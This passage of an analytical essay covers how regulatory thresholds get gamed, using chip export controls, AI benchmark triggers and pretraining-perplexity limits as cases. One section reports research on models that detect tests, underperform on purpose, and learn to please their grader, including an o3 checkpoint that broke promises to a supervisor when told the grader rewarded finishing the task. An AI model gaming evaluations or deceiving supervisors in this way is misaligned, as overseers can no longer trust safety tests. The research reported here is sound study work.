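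A compute threshold can miss dangerous models and cover harmless ones. An efficient developer might build a dangerous model with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, while a less efficient one might use 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to build a harmless model. No single compute threshold can cover the first model and exclude the second. A revenue limit like California's would exempt most startups from the heaviest duties, but it would also exempt a small company that had trained a dangerous model.

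## Chip export limits and products designed to fit under them

AI developers rarely publish their training compute, but chipmakers publish what their chips can do, so it is easy to see how they respond to export limits. The United States limited exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. Within a month Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for these chips, was openly selling one that matched a restricted chip in processing performance but had slower links to other chips. The government changed the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed new chips to fit under the new limits.

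### Two limits and two slower links

The US government wanted to keep China from using advanced chips for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. It can't track what buyers do with every chip, so it restricted chips by their specifications. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence for any chip that reached both of two limits, and officials would refuse most applications.

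The first limit was a processing performance score of 4,800. The score is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For example, a chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. The second limit was 600 gigabytes per second for a chip's links to other chips. Training a large model can take thousands of chips that constantly share results, and slow links leave them waiting for data.

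Nvidia's A100 was only just over the first limit and exactly at the second. The newer H100 was so far over the first that Nvidia would have had to remove about 70% of its processing performance to comply. Slowing the links was much cheaper, and Nvidia did this for both chips:

| Chip | Processing performance (limit 4,800) | Link speed (limit 600 GB/s) | Licence needed for China? |
|---|---|---|---|
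| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No |

Nvidia confirmed the A800 on 7 November 2022, a month after the rule (Lee, 2022, *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*). The chip had gone into production in the third quarter. Nvidia had time to prepare because the government had already restricted the A100 in late August. The H800 followed in March 2023.

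Wayne Lam, an analyst, told Lee that the A800 looked like a repackaged A100, but he also called its slower links a clear downgrade for a data centre that uses thousands of chips together. The H800 is harder to reconcile with the rule's purpose, because Chinese companies could buy it freely even though it had three times the processing performance of the A100, which they could not buy without a licence.

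### DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that matched leading American models on several benchmarks. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the company trained it on 2,048 H800s. The final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, not counting earlier research and experiments.

V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a third of the EU's compute threshold.

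DeepSeek's engineers had to work around slow connections. They designed the model so that each token needs data from at most four servers, and they set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15%, to manage communication. They would have had to do some of this work with H100s too, because the connections between servers are separate from the links that Nvidia had slowed, and are even slower.

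V3 is good evidence that a skilled team could train a very capable model on compliant chips. It doesn't show how much better the model would have been with H100s, or whether DeepSeek could have done the same with the weaker chips that a stricter rule would have allowed. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

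### Did the government want companies to sell these chips?

A government that sets a limit normally accepts products below it. Nvidia told Lee that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. Nvidia was open with investors too. DIGITIMES reported that in August 2023 the company was still telling them that the A800 and H800 were alternatives that needed no licence. By then the government had known about the A800 for nine months and had allowed its sale to continue.

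The bureau had also said it wanted a calibrated approach that did not unduly interfere with trade. On this view, Chinese companies were meant to keep buying less capable American chips.

The government rejected this reading of the A800 and H800 in October 2023. In its revised rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security said that some chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It added a new limit "to prevent technical workarounds". Nvidia (2023) told investors that the revised rule covered both the A800 and the H800.

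Slowing the links was therefore gaming in the sense used here. It was lawful, and it brought the chips under the limit while preserving most of their value for training. But the design of the 2022 rule encouraged this. The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so a company could avoid it by lowering just one number.

### The 2023 limits and four chips just below them

CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, points out that the revised rule dropped the limit on link speed, which Nvidia had designed around. The rule kept the performance score, now called total processing performance, and added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

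Density matters because a buyer can combine small chips. If Nvidia had cut the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have scored about 3,950, below the limit of 4,800. But each would still have had the H100's density of about 19, far above the new limits. For data-centre chips, the rules for exports to China were:

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
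| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify the government, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify the government, which has 25 days to object |

Chips for gaming and other uses outside data centres were exempt if they scored below 4,800. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's best gaming chip, scored about 5,300, so the rule covered it.

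By early November 2023, about three weeks after the announcement, trade reports were describing three new Nvidia data-centre chips for China. A slower version of the gaming chip followed in December. Their scores, calculated from their published specifications, were:

| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Closest limit | Distance below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Performance of 2,400 | 1.3% |
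| L20 | 1,912 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 | 2% |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Performance of 1,600 | 3.5% |
| RTX 4090 D | about 4,700 | Exempt | Performance of 4,800 | 2% |

This is bunching, as with the Japanese cars, but detecting it doesn't require statistics. The motive is obvious because four chips were made for one market, each just below a different part of the rule.

Performance density is also a ratio, so a company can lower it by making the chip bigger or slower. The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 but has only 15% of its processing performance, so a buyer would need almost seven H20s to match one H100 on that measure. The change from H100 to H20 was a large loss for anyone training a model, unlike the change from H100 to H800.

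### Why the H20 was good at running models

Neither of the 2023 measures included memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3,350 gigabytes per second for the usual H100. Since the revised rule no longer limited link speed, Nvidia also gave the H20 the H100's link speed of 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice the H800's.

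Memory speed matters because a language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the parameters the model uses. If a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, the chip reads 70 gigabytes per token. An H20 can do that 57 times a second and an H100 48 times, so for a single user the H20, which the rule allowed, is about 19% faster than the banned H100. Each token needs about 140 billion operations, so at 57 tokens a second the H20 uses less than 3% of its processing performance.

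The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many people at once, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. In this example, the H20's processing performance limits it to about 2,100 tokens a second in total. The H100 has a much higher limit and overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users. These figures leave out the memory that each user's conversation takes up, and including it would favour the H20.

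Running models also became more important after Nvidia designed the H20, because reasoning models released from late 2024 write many more tokens per question, both in training and in use. The H20 was therefore useful partly because of misfit (the rule left out memory) and partly because of drift (memory became more valuable).

heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* reports that Chinese companies at first spurned Nvidia's export chips but ordered more H20s in early 2025 to run DeepSeek's models. Some of those orders may have been stockpiling, since many people expected the new Trump administration to restrict the chip.

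On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of them. Officials had stopped using link bandwidth as a measure in 2023 and had not previously included memory bandwidth.

### What the limits cost

The limits were expensive for Nvidia even though it kept finding products it could sell. Fortune (2024) reported that China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had fallen from as much as a quarter to a "mid-single-digit percentage" by February 2024. Sales recovered somewhat with the H20, which brought in $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025. In the same quarter, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for excess H20 stock and purchase commitments because the new licence requirement had reduced demand for the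 chip (Nvidia, 2025).

These figures measure an American company's loss, which the government was trying to limit, and are only indirect evidence about Chinese AI. Chinese buyers' early reluctance to take the export chips, Liang's complaint and the H20's low processing performance all suggest that the downgrade was noticeable. The limits probably made training in China slower and more expensive, though it is unclear by how much.

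### Easier licences and rented chips

The H20 restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025 the administration signalled that it might allow sales again as part of a trade truce with China, Fortune (2025) reported. In January 2026 it went further and replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to sell chips such as the H200 to China, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Sellers had to meet conditions including testing in the United States and checks on customers.

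The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 and much more memory. The government had thus given Nvidia a way to export a chip almost seven times as powerful as the H20, which it had restricted nine months earlier. Nvidia didn't need to redesign anything to benefit. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

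The government was meanwhile tightening the rules outside China. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Renting gave the company computing power without any chip being exported to China. Buying chips through a foreign subsidiary, however, required a licence. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stated that this requirement covered sales to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever the buyer was located. Quartz (2026) reported that it dated from November 2023, so a company that had bought chips this way without a licence since then had broken the rules rather than gamed them.

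A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from getting around the export limits by renting remote access to chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for American companies.

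"Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, or about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million. If DeepSeek had rented chips with a combined TPP just under 12 million, the main part of V3's training would have taken almost five months instead of less than two. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on those rented chips would take about 12 years at the same efficiency.

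The new limit is another notch, and a company might try to stay below it by renting from several data centres. The rule adds together data centres that are "linked", meaning they share resources and balance work between them. That should make it hard to split a training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Splitting the work of answering users' questions would be easier, since each question can go to a different place. Morrison Foerster is already advising operators with several sites to check whether the government would count those sites as linked, and to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers.

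### Months between rule and product

The whole sequence took just over four years:

| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Rule limits performance and link speed | |
| November 2022 | Nvidia confirms the A800 | 1 month |
| March 2023 | Nvidia introduces the H800 | 4 months |
| October 2023 | Revised rule covers both chips | 7 months |
| November 2023 | Reports describe the H20 | 3 weeks |
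| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence | 17 months |
| July 2025 | Government signals it may allow H20 sales | 3 months |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | 6 months |
| November 2026 | Rule on data centres abroad | 10 months |

Nvidia could respond within weeks because it was adapting chips it already made. The government took 11 months to restrict the A800 and 17 to restrict the H20. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a limit to give China AI capability, she would control it the next day. The government restricted the H20 16 months later. The rule on renting took longer still. The bureau noted in October 2023 that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad and asked for comments on what to do, but it didn't issue the rule until 37 months later.

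This is still quicker than the IMO's five-year review of the carbon rating. The bureau doesn't need other countries to agree, and it can put a rule into force before considering comments.

Even a short delay before a rule takes effect gives companies time to act. The October 2023 rule was due to take effect after 30 days, and Nvidia reportedly tried to use that time to deliver orders meant for 2024. About a week after the announcement, Nvidia disclosed that the government had made the restrictions on its chips effective immediately, according to Fortune (2023).

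Tightening a rule also doesn't remove the chips already sold. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China for only about seven months, but DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and released it 14 months after those sales had to stop.

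## Benchmark scores as triggers for AI safeguards

A chip's specifications are the same whoever reads them, but someone has to test a language model to find out what it can do, and the score depends on the questions, the tools the model may use and how hard the tester tries. Developers therefore have more ways to influence a test score than to influence a count of operations.

### Who acts on a score

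Article 51 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". The European Commission can use benchmarks, among other evidence, to assess whether a model has them, even if the model is below the compute threshold. Under an annex to the Act, the Commission should also consider how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomously it works and what tools it can use. But the Act doesn't specify a test or a passing score. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the bar rises as the leading models improve, and a model can fall below it without becoming less dangerous.

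Companies' own safety frameworks are more specific. Anthropic has separate thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons, and updated both in 2026, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026). The company writes the thresholds, chooses most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It may revise a threshold because it is out of date, or relax it because it has become inconvenient.

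A carmaker wants a low official CO2 figure for both buyers and the regulator. An AI developer wants high scores on the tests that customers look at and low scores on the tests that trigger safeguards. Both kinds of test sometimes measure the same ability, which gives the public some protection. A company that advertises its model as excellent at finding flaws in software can't easily tell a regulator that the model would be useless to a hacker. The public has less protection when the ability is one that no company would advertise, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon.

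### Leaked questions and different setups

The trillions of words a developer collects for training may include a test's questions and answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions unaided and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of all the questions. It will score 68%, and the score alone doesn't show that memorisation added eight points.

If the developer collected the answers by accident, this is misfit, and in a test of dangerous abilities it at least errs on the side of caution. But a developer could also game the test by removing everything that resembles its questions from the training data and leaving in the rest of the subject. Removing all the material on making pathogens more infectious, by contrast, might produce a safer model.

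A test's setup can matter more than leaked answers. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model handles unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize as reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% that November on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% on the standard one.

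If a rule had required safeguards at a score of 80%, GPT-6.2 Astra would have needed them under one setup but not the other. The standard setup is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the adapted one is more relevant to deciding whether a model needs safeguards, because someone who wants its help with an attack can adapt the setup too.

A single score also hides the difference between what a model can do and what it does reliably. Kelly et al. (November 2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Kelly et al. argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and don't show its worst.

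Whether a model's best or worst performance matters depends on what the test is for. A model that solves a dangerous problem one time in ten has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30 independent tries, so its best performance is what matters to an attacker who can recognise a correct answer. Worst performance matters for a safeguard, because if a model refuses dangerous requests 99% of the time, somebody who sends a thousand of them can expect about ten answers.

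### Effort, selection and saturation

A low score may mean only that the testers didn't try very hard. For example, if a model could answer 80% of the questions on a test of dangerous knowledge but refuses nine times out of ten, it will score 8%. That score fairly measures what an ordinary user would get, but not what a user could get by getting around the refusals.

Outside testers often have less access than they need to find this out. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about that model's 2024 release, suggests that the UK's AI safety institute had only shallow access. It warns that users may bring out abilities that such testers miss, because users have much more time and can use later techniques. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

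A developer that runs a test several times can choose which result to report. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. If the developer runs the test ten times, the best score will be about 58% on average and the worst about 42%. The developer could use the best score in its marketing and the worst in its safety report, and both would be real results. It could do the same by choosing among tests instead of runs.

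Even a test that nobody games eventually becomes too easy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best model scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, and companies have since stopped reporting their scores, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Companies probably dropped MMLU because it no longer separated good models from better ones, not because they were hiding anything.

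Saturation is a bigger problem when a company uses a test to show that a model is safe. The company can argue that models lack the dangerous ability while they fail the test, but once they pass, it needs a harder test or a different argument. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have reached that point, according to ai.rud.is' commentary on the company's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with noticeably less conviction.

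### When training teaches a model to please its grader

Volkswagen's engineers had to write the defeat device that recognised an emissions test, but a language model can learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. Researchers have found that some models can detect when they are being tested, and that some deliberately perform below their ability.

Other models may do well on a test for the wrong reason. During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores the model's answers, and the developer hopes the model will learn the intended behaviour. The model may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model act the same way, so an ordinary test can't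 distinguish them.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set reversed the two. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise, for two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of the same training run:

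| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version looked very honest when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. When they described the opposite, it broke its promise almost every time, sometimes while acknowledging the conflict in its written reasoning.

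The same pattern appeared on average across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied from test to test. The grader's supposed preferences had more influence later in training, while comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed little. Højmark and colleagues used a training run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the public version of o3. But they expect reward-seeking to increase as companies do more reinforcement learning.

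If a model like the later version did well on a safety test, the developer would learn mainly that the model had correctly predicted what the test rewards. The result would be weak evidence of how the model behaves when there is no grader or the grader is easy to fool. A regulator who audited the developer might find nothing wrong, because the developer had run a fair test and believed the result. Training against bad behaviour might not help, since it may only teach the model more about what graders reward in that situation.

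### Measuring a model before reinforcement learning

One way to avoid some of these problems is to measure the model earlier, after pre-training but before reinforcement learning. At that stage a language model mostly just predicts text, and perplexity measures how well it does so. The calculation uses the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities)

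Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, and the fourth root of that is 0.354. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. If a better model gives the second token a probability of 1/2, the perplexity falls to 2.38.

Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. It is 1.04 for the first model and 0.87 for the second, and lower is better.

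In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using this measure for shared safety standards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of data. He also published OpenAI's log-perplexity figures, which companies rarely reveal. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70.

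Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. The figures cover 13 models, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. At the recent rate, log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

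Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and to cross each one only once people have become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman on 30 November, supports the idea. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the statement doesn't give the first limit, name anybody to check compliance or set a penalty.

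Perplexity reflects gains in pre-training efficiency, which a compute threshold misses, and it has no maximum score, unlike MMLU. It presumably has a lowest possible value, since nobody can predict text perfectly, but Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows what that value is.

He also acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies. Each company tests on its own data, and models divide text into tokens differently. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could solve this fairly easily with a shared set of test data.

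### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures and a reply. He considers loss an excellent research tool but argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

His evidence for the first point includes OpenAI's own models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures, which compare loss with a score for general ability that combines many benchmarks:

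| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, though their scores differed less, at 130, 133 and 140.

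The gap is even larger over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's pre-training improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's level would therefore have interfered with very few of OpenAI's releases in that time.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He calculated how the ability scores of 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, depended on their perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. If this holds for the leading companies' models, the limit could at most halve the speed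 of progress.

The uncertainty range runs from 35% to 75% of the normal speed, and Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to unreleased models. The result also comes from a period without a limit. Under a limit, developers would put more of their money into reinforcement learning, so progress might slow by less than half.

Perplexity can also mislead when reinforcement learning isn't involved. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that choosing the model with the lowest perplexity doesn't always select the most accurate one, because perplexity also rewards confidence. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. The first gives every correct answer a probability of 60%, so its preferred answer is always right, and its perplexity is 1.67. The second gives the correct answer a probability of 99% on nine questions out of ten and 40% on the tenth, so it is wrong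 a tenth of the time, but its perplexity is lower, at 1.11.

### How a developer could raise its perplexity

Under a limit, developers would want their perplexity to look higher than it needs to be. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable.

A subtler version might be enough. Suppose a common token makes up 1% of the test text, and the developer lowers the probability the model assigns to it by a factor of 22,000. That raises the log-perplexity by about 0.10. A model at 0.76 would appear to be at 0.86, two-thirds of the way back to GPT-4. The developer could undo the change with a little further training after the measurement.

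An auditor who looked at the probabilities would spot that trick. A developer might also change how its model divides text into tokens, or train it to predict several tokens at once, and these changes are harder to judge. Either might raise the measured perplexity, but the developer might have a good technical reason for it.

Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning may be the most serious. If a limit applies only to pre-training, companies can still make models more capable through reinforcement learning, and in the o3 experiment more of that training was associated with more reward-seeking. The limit could then make other safety tests less trustworthy. Lorica notes that companies could also use the wait to find better pre-training methods, then apply them all at once if the limit rose.

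Larsen and colleagues share most of these worries but would still support the limit. They expect it to slow progress, think others would notice the worst gaming, and see what the measure leaves out as a reason to add more limits. They also think existing pre-trained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If so, the limit would come too late to prevent that.

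Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than this exchange suggests. Pachocki proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements, and he himself listed progress outside pre-training as a problem. According to Faisal, Kaplan supports publishing loss figures but would base limits on a score for the finished model's ability, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

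### Combining many benchmarks into one score

The ability scores in Kaplan's comparison come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI created. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes, explains that it uses a statistical method called item response theory, which places models and tests on the same scale. In a simple version, a model's chance of success depends only on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty:

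chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>difficulty − ability</sup>)

Suppose one model takes only an easy test and scores 88%, which puts its ability 2 units above the test's difficulty. Another takes only a hard test and scores 50%, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. If other models' results show that the hard test is 3 units harder than the easy one, the second model is 1 unit more capable despite its lower score. New tests can therefore replace saturated ones while abilities are still measured on the same scale.

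The index measures finished models, so its scores include gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's pretraining loss shows no such change until early 2026, so a regulator watching only the loss would have noticed an acceleration almost two years late.

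A composite score is harder to game than a single test, because leaked answers to one benchmark change it only a little. But the index can estimate a model's ability from any subset of tests, so a developer that chooses the subset still has some influence over the result. When scores are near the maximum, a few faulty questions or leaked answers can also change the estimate a lot, because on the simple formula a rise from 98% to 99% implies as much extra ability as a rise from 50% to 67%.

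For safeguards, the bigger drawback is that the index measures general ability. If one of 20 equally weighted tests covers virology, a 40-point gain on that test raises the average by only 2 points. A threshold on the average could miss a specialised model that is dangerous only in virology.

According to the *Epoch AI* page of the same notes, Anthropic's version draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Secret questions are less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders can't check the score when the developer also owns the questions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose in *How to pace the US frontier* that the government measure capabilities with something like the Epoch index, including some private benchmarks, and that outside evaluators test companies' internal models.

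### METR's reviews of Anthropic's claim of low risk

Anthropic's August report, which covers models up to July 2026, shows how far such evidence can support a judgment about a model's overall risk. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, was low. The previous report had called it very low.

METR published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the conclusion as their best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

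The safety case therefore depends heavily on tests of what the models can't do, and it will weaken as the models improve unless the other evidence gets stronger. Once models saturate a test, it no longer supports the case, and a model that hid an ability would make the case look stronger than it was.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

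METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated AI research twice. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. For the August report, METR had a private version and extensive other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Even with that much access, METR did not reach a definite answer on whether the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it thought this plausible.

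## Which lessons carry over and how thresholds can be made harder to game

When a regulator tightens a rule, firms work harder to meet it, partly by gaming it. Whether the stricter rule does more good than harm depends on how much the gaming costs firms and how much damage it does.

### A model of real effort and gaming

Economists have studied a similar problem inside companies. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how an employer should pay somebody who has several tasks, some of them hard to measure. In one of its examples, teachers paid according to test scores may neglect creative thinking and writing to drill the skills on the test. The paper shows that a fixed wage with no bonus can be the best contract, even when the employer has a good measure of part of the work.

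The same approach gives a simple model of a regulated firm. The firm can improve its score through real effort, a, or gaming, g. It earns b for each unit of improvement, in avoided penalties or extra sales, and each further unit costs more than the last:

profit = b(a + g) − a²/2 − kg²/2

The number k is the cost of gaming relative to real effort. The firm does more of each until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which is b. The next unit costs a for real effort and kg for gaming, so the firm chooses a = b and g = b/k. Real effort therefore makes up k/(k + 1) of the measured progress.

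If each unit of real effort does one unit of good and each unit of gaming does h units of harm, the net effect is:

b − h × b/k = b(1 − h/k)

Tightening the rule means raising b. That helps if h is smaller than k and backfires if h is larger. Here are two invented cases, both with b = 1 and h = 1:

| | Gaming is expensive (k = 4) | Gaming is cheap (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Real effort | 1 | 1 |
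| Gaming | 0.25 | 2 |
| Measured progress | 1.25 | 3 |
| Real share of progress | 80% | 33% |
| Net effect | +0.75 | −1 |
| Net effect if b doubles | +1.5 | −2 |

A regulator who saw only the measured progress would think the second rule was working better.

Some of the earlier evidence gives rough values for k and h. Reynaert attributed 30% of the extra improvement in European car ratings to technology and 70% to gaming, which corresponds to a k of about 0.43. Gaming cost carmakers little, but taping up a test car doesn't make the cars on sale dirtier. So h was close to zero, and the standard still reduced emissions.

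For the CII, h is much higher. The tanker's 5,000-mile detour improved its score by 4.4% and raised its emissions by 7.5%. Burning 4.4% less fuel would have improved the score just as much and cut emissions by 4.4%, so h is about 1.7. If the ship would otherwise have burned fuel at anchor, h is about 0.7. A stricter CII would backfire only if detours cost less than 0.7 to 1.7 times as much as real savings. Detours probably cost more than this for most ships, because slowing down saves money on fuel, except for ships that already sail as slowly as they can.

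In the model, the firm is paid for every unit of improvement in its score, whereas most rules in shipping and AI set a threshold. If a firm has to improve its score by M and does so at the lowest cost, it uses kM/(k + 1) of real effort and M/(k + 1) of gaming. The share of real effort and the condition for backfiring stay the same, but gaming now replaces real effort instead of adding to it. With k = 0.5, an owner who needed a 9% better score would get three points from real savings and six from gaming.

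The smooth cost curve also means that the first bit of gaming costs almost nothing, so the model always predicts some gaming. In practice, gaming often has a fixed cost, such as that of designing a new chip, so a firm may not game at all until the reward covers that cost, and then game a lot. The cost can also fall once somebody has worked out a method. The model leaves out misfit, drift and fraud. For AI, nobody can quantify h.

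It does show that a regulator can make gaming more expensive, choose a measure that firms can game only in harmless ways, or offer weaker rewards. Weaker rewards reduce real effort as well as gaming, and the CII's mild penalties may have done both. Another option, which Holmstrom and Milgrom point out, is to restrict the unwanted activity directly. They expect employers to do this most when performance is hard to measure.

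### Five measures compared

| Measure | What gaming costs | Harm from gaming | Who controls the measure | How to verify it | Speed of drift |
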